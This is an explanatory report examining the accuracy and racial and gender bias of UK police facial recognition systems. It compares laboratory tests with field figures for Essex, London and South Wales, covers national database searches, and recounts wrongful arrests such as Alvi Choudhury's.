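The two studies' results on bias are more similar than their headline findings. According to Jennings, the Cambridge study found that the system correctly identified ten more people per 100 among Black people than among white people. In the laboratory's test, the true positive identification rate was 94.3% for Black men and 86.5% for white men, a gap of nearly eight percentage points. But the laboratory found no statistically significant variation when it compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity.

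It remains unclear whether the system identifies Black men and white men at different rates. The gap between them is about three times its standard error, which would normally be strong evidence of a real difference, but picking the highest and lowest of six groups after seeing the results exaggerates the gap. The laboratory also notes that more Black participants attended on 28 July 2022, the day with the highest TPIR, so part of the gap probably reflects the conditions that day.

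A higher recognition rate harms only people on the watchlist, who are more likely to be caught if they are Black. Bland told Wilding and Booth that this "warrants further investigation". Essex Police says its records show no disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest. But the force does not routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, so a count of arrests by ethnicity can't show whether the system misses white suspects more often.

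False alerts matter more to innocent passers-by, and the force's summary of them is more reassuring than the data. Jennings writes that the Cambridge study found no disparity in incorrect identifications. But Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample, and that the researchers thought chance alone an unlikely explanation. If each misidentified person had a one in four chance of being Black, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

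The seven false alerts in the laboratory's test at a threshold of 55 involved one Asian man, one Black woman and one Black man. The laboratory called the algorithm equitable at that setting because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but it also said there were too few alerts to reveal any difference. At a threshold of 50, with 21 false alerts, the difference was significant. The false positive identification rate was 1.71% for Black participants and zero for white participants, against a list of 180,000.

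At a threshold of 55, the system makes so few false alerts that any unfairness in them is hard to detect and, with a short watchlist, would affect few people. At lower thresholds, the algorithm confuses Black people with others more often. The laboratory's finding is therefore narrower than Corsight AI's claim that the report proves accuracy and fairness "are not competing priorities".

### On the street

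Jennings counted 76 deployments before the force stopped them in August 2025, with 2,586,230 faces scanned, 350 positive alerts, four false alerts and 120 arrests. Precision was therefore about 99%, with one false alert for every 650,000 faces. At the laboratory rate of one in 57,000, for a watchlist of 1,800, there would have been about 45 false alerts, roughly 11 times as many as occurred in the field.

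The prediction was uncertain. The laboratory estimated an FPIR of 0.17% with its full list, with a standard error of 0.13 points. It also tested a list with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, and none of its white participants set off a false alert at a threshold of 55. Most people in Essex are white. If most people on the force's watchlists are too, the system would probably produce fewer false alerts there, but the force's records aren't enough to confirm this.

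Some false alerts may also have gone unnoticed. Essex Police counts an alert as false when an operator or an officer decides that the person is someone else, and officers don't stop everyone. The force would have had to overlook about 40 false alerts among the 350 to match the laboratory's rate. That seems unlikely because an operator compares the two pictures for each alert.

Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* gave the force's earlier results, up to February 2025, as one incorrect alert in 383,356 match attempts. The system was "99.9997 percent" accurate if only false alerts count as errors, but that figure doesn't measure how often it missed people it should have flagged.

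The published accuracy figure would be the same however many people on the watchlists the system missed. Suppose that about 346 of the alerts were correct and that the Cambridge TPIR of 50.7% applied on the street. About 680 people on the watchlists would then have walked past the cameras, and the system would have missed about 336 of them. Adding the four false alerts gives 340 errors in 2,586,230 faces, so the system would have handled 99.987% of faces correctly while missing about half the people the police were looking for. At the laboratory's TPIR of 89.3%, it would have missed about 41 people.

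Essex Police gets some of these numbers wrong on its web page. It says the four false alerts came from "more than 108,000 faces", which understates the number of faces by a factor of about 24 and makes the system look worse than it was. It also gives the likelihood of a false alert as less than 0.2%, "equating to" fewer than one per 57,000 faces. These figures don't match, since 0.2% is one in 500, because the force has combined the laboratory's rate for 180,000 listed faces with its rate for 1,800.

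### The pause

Three of the four false alerts came within nine days in August 2025. Their causes matter to anyone relying on a laboratory result. On its web page, Essex Police attributes all four to poor-quality pictures on the watchlist. In its operating procedure, Essex Police (2026) also blames image quality for the August alerts and denies an error in the algorithm. Jennings's account of the individual cases fits this explanation less neatly.

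On 18 August the picture was only 1.9 kilobytes, and the system should have rejected it. On 23 August the picture was of reasonable quality, and the match scored 55.19, barely over the threshold. On 26 August the picture was a large file showing a missing child in profile. The person officers stopped looked very similar, and the match scored 75.46.

No false alert in the laboratory's test scored above 61. Its watchlist pictures were police custody photographs, which are normally taken from the front, so the test could not show how the system performs when a force loads a profile picture from another source. Raising the threshold from 55 to 60 would have stopped the alert of 23 August but not the one of 26 August.

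The force's last deployment before the pause was on 26 August. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the ICO published an audit that mentioned it, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The force has given different reasons for the pause. Jennings writes that it paused to analyse the August false alerts and fix the system, but elsewhere in the same document he lists the pause among its responses to the Cambridge report. A separate force summary and a force spokesperson gave only the Cambridge findings as the reason. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes the pause to the ICO's audit, but the ICO did that work in November, more than two months after the last deployment.

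The false alerts and the bias finding could both have contributed. Essex Police received the Cambridge report three months before the laboratory's, and the ethics committee was discussing both sets of results by 20 November, so the Cambridge findings had probably reached the force by late August.

Corsight and the force changed the system during the pause. The software now tries to match a passing face only once it is at least 60 pixels across, up from 50, and rejects watchlist pictures in which the face is under 100 pixels wide. Corsight also says it has altered the algorithm to reduce the difference in recognition rates between groups. Both evaluations tested the system before these changes, so neither TPIR applies to the version now in use.

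### Choosing the threshold

The two evaluations gave the force conflicting advice, so it asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. He advised against a threshold above 55, because the system would miss more offenders, and against one below 50 without an exceptional operational need. He said the force could use 51, but that the 1.7-point gain in the TPIR was "not necessarily worth" the 0.23-point rise in the false alert rate. The force kept the threshold at 55.

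The increase of 0.23 points fits the laboratory's results for its list of 180,000 faces. With a list of 2,000, the increase is about 0.0026 points, or one extra false alert per 39,000 faces. Over the 2.6 million faces scanned before the pause, that would mean about 66 more false alerts for about seven more correct ones, which is still a poor trade-off. But the force's real false alert rate was less than a tenth of the laboratory's. If that ratio held at 51, there would be five or six more false alerts, roughly equal to the number of extra correct ones. The balance would be better still if the Cambridge team is right that the system misses half the people sought, because there would be more of them left to find.

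The laboratory's fairness criteria also do not rule out a lower setting. With 1,800 people on the watchlist, the laboratory considered the algorithm equitable at 50 and at 45, because even Black women, the group with the most false alerts, would stay under the College of Policing's suggested limit of one in 1,000. At 40, they would exceed it.

Essex Police's procedure sets the same limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces, and both the force and its supplier, in its announcements, measure the system against it. This is a very loose standard for a system like this. At that rate, the system would have produced nearly 2,600 false alerts before the pause, compared with about 350 correct ones, so roughly seven in eight alerts would have been wrong.

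### Since April 2026

The force resumed deployments in April 2026. By the end of July, the system had scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and raised 173 alerts, according to a company announcement reported by Biometric Update. Officers acted on 143 of the alerts and made 57 arrests, and there were no false matches. Your Thurrock's *Essex Police make 38 Live Facial Recognition arrests in May* (2026) gives a total of 162 arrests from August 2024 to the start of June 2026.

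The absence of false alerts among 353,000 faces isn't enough to conclude that the changes reduced them. At the rate before the pause, we would expect about half a false alert in that many faces, so zero was the most likely result even without the changes. One puzzling entry in the force's log lists 15 alerts, all recorded as correct, and one "incorrect intervention". Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, or someone may have filled in the wrong column.

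Alerts have become more frequent. Before the pause, the system raised an average of 4.6 positive alerts per deployment, or one for every 7,400 faces. Since April it has averaged 7.9, or one for every 2,000 faces, with watchlists of about the same length. The altered software may be finding people it used to miss. The force may also be choosing better locations or putting more local people on its lists, or the new minimum face size may have reduced the number of faces it counts. To tell these explanations apart, the force would have to repeat the Cambridge researchers' February 2025 test, which sent people secretly added to the watchlist past its vans.

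## How has live facial recognition performed since the first police trials?

British police forces were testing live facial recognition eight years before Essex Police sent out its vans. The Metropolitan Police first used it at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016 (ICO, 2019), and South Wales Police followed at the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017. Both forces came to use NEC's NeoFace software. The Metropolitan Police writes that the two forces already knew from NIST's tests that NeoFace used a high-performing algorithm. Those tests used stored photographs, so they gave little indication of how well the software would work on a crowded street.

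### The first trials

Around the Cardiff final, the South Wales system raised 2,470 alerts, of which 173 were correct. Critics said that more than nine in ten alerts were wrong. The force blamed poor-quality watchlist pictures supplied by UEFA and other organisations, and said that no false alert had led to an arrest. The system would also have looked poor if judged by false alerts per face scanned. The College of Policing later set a limit of one per 1,000 faces, and to stay within it with 2,297 false alerts, the cameras would have had to scan about 2.3 million faces, more than six times the population of Cardiff.

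Bethan Davies, Martin Innes and Andrew Dawson of Cardiff University published an evaluation of the force's trials in 2018. In their field tests, which used a newer NEC algorithm than the one at the final, the system recognised volunteers on the watchlist about 76% of the time. That figure is a true positive identification rate (TPIR), whereas the 7% of alerts that were correct at the final is a precision, so one system could produce both. The two figures are not a before-and-after comparison, because they measure different things and the algorithm had changed.

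Germany's federal police tested three suppliers' systems at Berlin's Südkreuz station from August 2017 to July 2018. A few hundred volunteers, mostly regular commuters, carried transponders so that the police would know when each one passed. The police announced an average hit rate above 80% and a false alert rate below 0.1%.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, objected that the 80% came from combining the three systems. The best single system found about 69% of the volunteers in the first half of the trial and about 83% in the second, and the other two did worse. Counting an alert from any one system as a hit raises both the hit rate and the false alert rate, while requiring all three to agree lowers both. A buyer can't take the hit rate from one rule and the false alert rate from the other.

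The Berlin police correctly calculated the true-positive identification rate (TPIR) as the share of volunteers' walks past the cameras that produced a hit, and the false-positive identification rate (FPIR) as the share of other travellers who triggered a false alert. At an FPIR of 0.1%, a station with 90,000 travellers a day, roughly the traffic at Südkreuz, would have about 90 false alerts daily. The trial couldn't produce a useful figure for precision, the share of alerts that are correct, because its watchlist consisted of people who had agreed to walk past the cameras.

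### How 1 in 1,000 and 19% can both be true

The Metropolitan Police held ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six and published their report in July 2019. They analysed 42 alerts. Operators rejected 16 of them after comparing the pictures, and four people disappeared into the crowd before officers could reach them. Officers stopped the other 22 people, and the system had correctly identified eight of them.

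The academics' best-known figure was that 19% of matches, or eight of 42, were verified as correct. The police preferred to cite the false alert rate, about one in 1,000 passers-by. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a report for the National Physical Laboratory, gives the results behind the police figure. Over four deployments with 2,000 to 4,000 people on the watchlist, the system correctly identified about 72% of the watchlisted people who passed the cameras (the TPIR) and falsely flagged about 0.1% of other passers-by (the FPIR).

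If the 16 rejected alerts and 14 mistaken stops were all false alerts, a rate of one per 1,000 people would mean the cameras scanned about 30,000 people. That is plausible for six deployments, since as many people can pass the cameras on Oxford Street in a single summer's day.

| What the count is divided by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts analysed | 8 correct of 42 | 19% correct |
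| Alerts with a known outcome | 8 correct of 38 | 21% correct |
| People stopped | 8 correct of 22 | 36% correct |
| Passers-by (implied) | 30 false of about 30,000 | 0.1% false |

With a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 72%, eight correct alerts suggest that only about 11 people in the whole crowd were on the watchlist. With so few, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1% is enough for false alerts to far outnumber correct ones.

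The force's 0.1% figure was accurate, but the academics' figure was more relevant to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. About one alert in five was correct before an operator looked at the pictures, and about one in three afterwards. A force that quotes only the 0.1% leaves out the risk to the person stopped.

### The 2022 test of NEC's software

The two British forces then had the National Physical Laboratory test the version of NeoFace they were using. The laboratory ran it on footage from London and Cardiff from July and August 2022, and later ran the Essex software on the same footage. The 405 volunteers included police cadets aged 12 to 18. The watchlist combined the volunteers' pictures with about 178,000 police custody photographs.

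Mansfield tested five thresholds on NEC's scale, where the default is 0.60. The last column shows the false alerts scaled down to a watchlist of 10,000.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, list of 178,000 | FPIR expected, list of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | under 0.004% |

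The report's headline result at a threshold of 0.60 is better than the one in the table, with a TPIR of 89% and one false alert per 6,000 people for a list of 10,000. The laboratory got it by loosening the settings that decide which faces are good enough to process. The software then recognised more people but made a few more false matches, with an FPIR of 0.30% on the long list. A force can gain or lose several percentage points of TPIR without changing its threshold, so outsiders can't tell how the system performs from the threshold alone.

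Street conditions also affected performance. In Cardiff the temperature reached 33°C and the cameras malfunctioned, so the police replaced them with a single camera and skipped the usual set-up, and recognition fell significantly. The laboratory recovered the loss by replaying the video with looser settings, which the officers on Queen Street could not do that afternoon. On the most crowded day, the system recognised 91% of the taller volunteers but only 77% of those under 170 centimetres, probably because people in front hid the shorter volunteers from the camera.

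Mansfield rightly calls the results a considerable improvement on the earlier software. The true positive identification rate rose from about 72% to 89%. The earlier software's false positive identification rate was 0.1% with a watchlist of about 3,000, which would scale to about 0.33% with a watchlist of 10,000, roughly 20 times the new rate. The two tests were run on different days in different streets, so some of the improvement may be due to easier conditions.

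### London in 2025 and 2026

The Metropolitan Police now uses a threshold of 0.64, at which the laboratory saw no false alerts. Its watchlists have grown since 2023, when Mansfield wrote that the force had always used fewer than 10,000 pictures. Every list in 2026 has had more than 14,000.

The Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition produced ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%, and 962 arrests, according to the BBC. The force announced these results in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, which puts total arrests since the technology's introduction at more than 1,400. After a court ruled in 2026 that the force's policy complies with human rights law, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reported 12 false alerts among more than three million faces for the previous year.

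The Metropolitan Police log for 2026 covers 295 deployments from 6 January to 16 October. The cameras scanned about 4.65 million faces and raised 2,878 alerts, of which the force recorded 17 as false. By that count, precision was about 99.4%, with about one false alert per 270,000 faces. Ten years after the first trial, the force put cameras at four sites around the Notting Hill Carnival, where they scanned about 293,000 faces over two days and raised 221 alerts. One alert was false, and police made 129 arrests.

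Precision has risen since 2019 partly for reasons other than better software. The force now gets a correct alert for about every 1,600 faces, compared with perhaps one for every 3,750 in the trials that the Essex academics watched. Longer watchlists and the choice of crime hotspots probably explain much of this difference. If the false positive identification rate (FPIR) had stayed at 0.1%, the higher rate of correct alerts would have raised precision only from about 20% to 38%. The rest of the rise came from a fall in false alerts.

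That fall has several causes, which the published data can't fully separate. The laboratory's test showed that the algorithm had improved. The higher threshold also helped. At 0.60, the laboratory's rates imply about 1,200 false alerts in 2026 instead of 17, although the test of the Essex software overestimated false alerts on the street by a factor of about 11. Better watchlist pictures may also have contributed. Poor pictures had caused extra false alerts in earlier deployments, so Mansfield left out about 2,000 that the software rejected at its default settings.

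The higher threshold also makes the system miss more people on the watchlists. At the laboratory's TPIR of 79%, the 2,861 alerts that were not false would mean that about 3,600 people on the watchlists walked past and the system missed about 760 of them. At 0.60 it would have caught about 220 more, but with several hundred extra false alerts, perhaps more than a thousand. The force has in effect decided that catching those 220 people does not justify the extra false alerts. That is a good trade for innocent passers-by, but the force mentions only the avoided false alerts in its announcements.

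Two different measures are both called the "false alert rate", which still causes confusion. According to South West Londoner, a local news site, false alerts in London fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, a reduction of more than 99%. These figures are shares of alerts, while the force's own figure of 0.0003% is a share of faces, so the 0.56% is about 2,000 times as high. The 87.5% is also a weak baseline because it came from a single deployment at Oxford Circus, where seven of eight alerts were false.

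Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch also told the BBC that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The force counts an alert as correct when it identifies the right person, whatever happens next. At the 2026 carnival, about a third of the alerts led to no action. Some people are on a watchlist because a court has imposed conditions on them, and officers have no reason to arrest them if they are complying. Precision therefore measures identification and is little guide to whether the stop was worth making. Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly, offers her own tracking of the deployments in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* as an "alternative story" to the force's annual report.

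### Who the system wrongly flags

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The force pointed to the very small sample and wrote in its annual report that any imbalance was "not statistically significant", according to the BBC.

Whether the imbalance is statistically significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. At the 2021 census, about 13.5% of Londoners were Black. If the crowds had the same make-up, the chance of eight or more out of ten being Black would be about four in a million. Police often send the cameras to areas with larger Black populations, such as Brixton and Croydon, but even if 40% of the people scanned were Black, the chance would be only about 1%. By the usual test, the imbalance is insignificant only if at least 44% were Black. The force may have used a different comparison, but its defence looks weak on this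 one.

The result also fits the laboratory's findings. At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 volunteers whom NeoFace wrongly matched were Black and three were white, a statistically significant difference. At 0.60, with the looser settings, it wrongly matched four Asian and three Black volunteers and no white ones, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks. If false matches were spread in proportion to walks, there would be about a 2% chance that none of the seven was white. Mansfield classed the imbalance as not statistically significant, which is only just defensible for a comparison of all three groups.

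The makeup of the watchlist could cause false match rates to differ between groups even if the software treated all groups alike. A passer-by is most likely to match someone of the same sex and ethnicity, so a list with many Black people on it gives a Black passer-by more chances of a false match. Mansfield estimated the effect for a list of 10,000 people with the same demographic mix as the force's arrests. At a threshold of 0.60, the estimated false positive identification rate was between one in 4,300 and one in 4,700 for Black men, Black women and Asian men, and below one in 10,000 for the other three groups.

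Misses may also be uneven across demographic groups. The laboratory's system recognised 83% of Black women and 90% of everyone else. The p-value, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance, was 0.051, just above the 0.05 limit for significance that Mansfield had set beforehand. The study therefore reports no significant difference by ethnicity and sex, but with a result this close to the limit, it would be more accurate to call the question open.

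The 17 false alerts in 2026 would nearly triple the number available for such a test. But the log has no column for ethnicity, and in mid-November 2026 the force's web page still listed only the 2025 annual report.

Officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged in the 2025 figures, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. But in February 2024, officers near London Bridge held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false alert. South West Londoner reports that they demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents.

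### What the published counts still can't show

The largest gap is the number of people the cameras miss. The estimate of 760 missed people relies on cooperative volunteers filmed on sunny days. When Cambridge researchers tested the working Essex system in Chelmsford, it missed about half the people it should have found. The Essex system used different software, but if the London system did no better, it would have missed about 2,900 people in 2026, and its log would be the same.

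The number of faces is only an estimate, and it varies in ways that are hard to explain. On Wood Green's High Road, the system counted 31,385 faces and raised 19 alerts in just over six hours on 22 May. On 16 September it counted 4,324 faces and raised 15 alerts in under five hours. The cameras may have been in a quieter spot the second time, or the software may have counted faces differently. If the count changes with the settings, so does the false alert rate, even when the system makes the same number of mistakes.

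The log contains errors as well. The force recorded one false alert among 12,308 faces at a deployment in Uxbridge on 1 October as a rate of 0.00008%, when the correct figure is about 0.008%. The entry for King's Cross on 16 May lists three alerts and three arrests but does not mark any alert as true or false. These errors barely change the yearly totals, but they suggest that nobody checks the figures closely before publication.

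About 50 alerts are recorded as true but unconfirmed, and none as false but unconfirmed. Officers presumably never established who these people were, so the force is relying on the operator's comparison of the pictures. Even if all of these alerts were wrong, precision would still be nearly 98%, with one false alert for every 70,000 faces. False alerts would therefore still be rare, although the published false alert rate could be about four times too low.

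A police spokesman in South Wales said in 2025 that there had been "no false alerts for several years", according to Computer Weekly. He was responding to an ICO audit of the South Wales and Gwent forces, which he welcomed as independent assurance. The published summary gave the priority of each recommendation but no specifics. The ICO also audited the Metropolitan Police in November 2026. A force can satisfy the ICO, which enforces data protection law, without sending volunteers past its cameras to measure how many people the system misses.

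## Why can a near-perfect search algorithm point to the wrong person?

Live facial recognition can lead officers to stop the wrong passer-by, while a retrospective search can lead them to the home of someone who was never near the crime. The picture of the unknown suspect, called the probe image, typically comes from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera.

Britain's national system for these searches is the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, the pictures police take of people they have detained. The software comes from Cognitec, a German company. A trained operator reviews the results and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it.

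### Why a search always finds a lookalike

Without a threshold, the software always returns the highest-scoring photographs as a list of candidates. If the suspect is in the database, the top photograph is usually of the suspect. If not, it is of whoever looks most like the suspect in that picture.

This lookalike gets more convincing as the database grows, for the same reason that the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. A search of 19 million photographs has a good chance of finding a stranger whom a human reviewer would also mistake for the suspect.

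The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers searches with and without the right person in the database. The laboratory tested Cognitec's software on photographs of 401 volunteers from its 2022 study of NEC's system, plus about 180,000 custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police. In 3,513 searches, the database held another picture of the volunteer. The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of these searches (99.91%) and second in two. It could not process the image in the remaining search.

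The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph left out, so the correct answer was always "nobody". Without a threshold, the software still returns up to 200 candidates, all of them strangers. The TPIR and the FPIR are then both close to 100%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 99.91%, but if an investigator doesn't know whether the suspect is in the database, that figure isn't the chance that the first face on the list is the right one.

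### What a threshold costs, and who pays

When a threshold is set, the software can return an empty list. The laboratory tested five threshold settings on Cognitec's scale, where a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a correct match.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
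| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The rate for all Black volunteers combines very different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.8, searches with pictures of Black women returned a stranger 9.9% of the time, against 0.4% for Black men. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

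At 0.8, the false positive rate for white women was 0.1%, which makes the rate for Black women almost 100 times as high. That ratio is imprecise because 0.1% represents about one false positive in roughly 800 searches, and one more would have halved the ratio. Black women had nearly 60 false positives in fewer searches, so the disparity itself is beyond reasonable doubt. At 0.75 the ratio was about 12, but the absolute gap was wider, at 38.5% against 3.2%.

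A false match harms someone in the database, usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the probe image, whom the police have still not identified. The laboratory estimated who would wrongly come top of the list if police submitted probe images in proportion to their arrests. Black women make up about 1% of the arrests it used but would be 9% of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.7. White men make up 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of the false top candidates. The laboratory cautions that the choice of probe images can affect this balance more than the algorithm does. With equal numbers of probe images from each group, white men would be 4% of the false top candidates.

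At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software missed more suspects, and the rate again varied by group. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. Raising the threshold therefore shifts the differences between groups from false matches to missed suspects, which is better for innocent people but worse for victims of crime.

### Why the real database is harder

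The Police National Database holds about 106 times as many photographs as the laboratory used. If Cognitec's software compares the probe image with each photograph separately, the expected number of false matches grows in proportion. At 0.8, the laboratory's overall rate of 2.7% would become an average of about three false matches per search, and at 0.7 the average would be about 40. Some probe images would produce dozens and others none. These are only rough estimates, because the real database also has a different mix of people.

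The result at 0.9 is also less reassuring at this scale. Zero false positives in 3,914 searches is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.08%, by the international standard's rule of thumb. With 106 times as many photographs, that upper limit rises to roughly 8%.

The test pictures were also much better than most pictures from a crime scene. The laboratory photographed volunteers close up with a digital camera and smartphones, and some of the pictures were selfies. Photographers retook shots that were blurred or showed closed eyes. In the cropped images, a volunteer's eyes were about 200 pixels apart, while the live system on the Essex vans accepts whole faces only 60 pixels across. The reference photographs came from the same 2022 collection as the probe images, so nobody had aged between the two, whereas a custody photograph can be many years old.

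The laboratory acknowledges that probe images vary in quality in police work and that poorer ones change the scores, so a force may have to adjust its threshold. It did not measure how much the scores change. The test is therefore evidence that Cognitec's software handles clear pictures extremely well, but it gives hardly any information on how often the software identifies a burglar from doorbell camera footage.

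Some of the stored photographs are poor as well. In 2017 Paul Wiles, then the government's biometrics commissioner, warned that uneven custody pictures could produce "false intelligence or wrongful allegations", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Computer Weekly, citing an official review, reported that a software fault in Scotland has produced custody images so small that many cannot be searched on the national database. A search cannot find a suspect whose photograph is unsearchable, but it can still return other people.

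### The threshold that lasted a month

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's early findings of bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered them to raise the match threshold, which made the bias much smaller. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council's documents show that the higher threshold had reduced the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%, and describe it as having "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

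That fall doesn't show how many of the lost results were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the TPIR by only seven points. If the police's pictures were as good as the laboratory's and the higher setting was 0.9, the 14% of searches that still returned someone would include nearly every search in which the suspect was in the database. The suspect would then have been in the database in only about 15% of all searches, and close to three-quarters of the searches that returned possible matches at the old setting would have returned only strangers.

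The police's pictures are surely worse than that, and blur may also push the right person's score below the threshold. Some of the lost results, perhaps many, were therefore probably correct matches. Police could have found out by taking a sample of old searches in which the suspect was later identified and counting how many correct matches each setting returned. The documents that Wilding and Boffey describe count possible matches, which include false ones.

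The forces still had a reasonable argument. A live system needs a high threshold because its alerts prompt officers to act within seconds, but an investigator has time to look through a list, and one correct face among several wrong ones can solve a serious case. NIST also scores investigative searches without a threshold. Pete Fussey, the academic who observed London's early live trials, asked Wilding and Boffey whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The forces' argument therefore depends on human checks removing the false candidates before they do any harm.

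### The Home Office's reply

The laboratory's report came out on 4 December 2025. The Home Office replied that search results are intelligence, not evidence, that no decision is based on the algorithm alone, and that a trained user and an investigator both review every potential match. The Home Office had bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to examine the system, and the police had reissued their training and guidance. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

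The Home Office also wrote that, at the police's operational setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches, and that it was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". Neither the department nor the police chiefs would tell Wilding and Boffey what the setting was. In the laboratory's table, the TPIR reaches 99% only at a threshold of 0.8 or lower, and at 0.8 the FPIR for Black women is already 9.9%. If the 99% comes from that table, the "limited set of circumstances" includes the setting police ordinarily use.

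The replacement algorithm comes from IDEMIA. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its test, the software has settings with high search accuracy and no significant variation between demographic groups. IDEMIA's record on this is good, as it had the smallest ratio between groups in the NIST table that Computer Weekly checked against Corsight's claims. But Cognitec's software also had a setting, 0.85, at which it found 97.4% of the volunteers and differences in false positives between groups were not significant. Fairness in use will depend on whether police keep the new software at its fair settings once they have used it on poor pictures. The Home Office says that police can consider changing the national settings as a matter of operational policy.

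The Home Office planned to start operational tests of a replacement algorithm in early 2026. In November 2026 the inspectorate still described the existing algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so the replacement had evidently not yet replaced it at the time of the inspection.

### What inspectors found

In a November 2026 report, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face comparison software. That is about 216,000 searches with at least one face for an officer to consider. The share was 56% in 2024. A lower threshold, a larger database or a different way of counting could each explain the rise.

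Those figures don't include how many of the faces were correct. The closest thing to a field result comes from Scotland, where a review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and others found 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, or about 2%. Of these, 57 came from the Police National Database and the rest from a separate database of child abuse images. The 2% is not a true positive identification rate, because many of the people sought were probably in neither database, and Scotland's unsearchable custody pictures lowered it further. It does show that searches can produce few useful matches even when the algorithm is accurate.

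The inspectors mainly criticised the checks on search results. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence rather than evidence, and some acted on a potential match without making enough corroborating enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the result and took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

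The Home Office cited these safeguards in December 2025, and the forces' case for a low threshold depends on them. The inspectors found failures in only some cases, and Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, welcomed their recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". But poor record-keeping makes it hard to know how many failures there were. CaraComp reports that police do not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, the ICO's audits also found weaker compliance with data protection law in retrospective searches than in live facial recognition. In November 2026 the government announced plans for an independent watchdog.

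### An arrest in Southampton

According to the police chiefs' documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the national database as of November 2025. On 8 January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he had never visited the city and police held him for almost ten hours, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime.

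Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept the picture. He says the man in the CCTV footage looked about 18, had lighter skin and no beard, and resembled him only in having curly hair.

Thames Valley Police denied that the arrest was unlawful and said the decision rested on officers' own visual assessment after the software's match. Yet the force had also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Both statements can be true, because the officers' check wasn't independent of the software. The software had already searched millions of photographs for the face most like the suspect's, so an officer who then compared the two pictures was judging the same resemblance again. That comparison can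 catch an obvious mistake, and by Choudhury's account it should have done so here, but it adds little when the two people look very alike. Evidence of where a person was, such as phone records or a work calendar, is much more useful because the search didn't select for it.

### Detroit and Jacksonville

American police made similar mistakes earlier. In January 2020, Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A search by the Michigan State Police had matched a poor surveillance image to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him out of a set of photographs.

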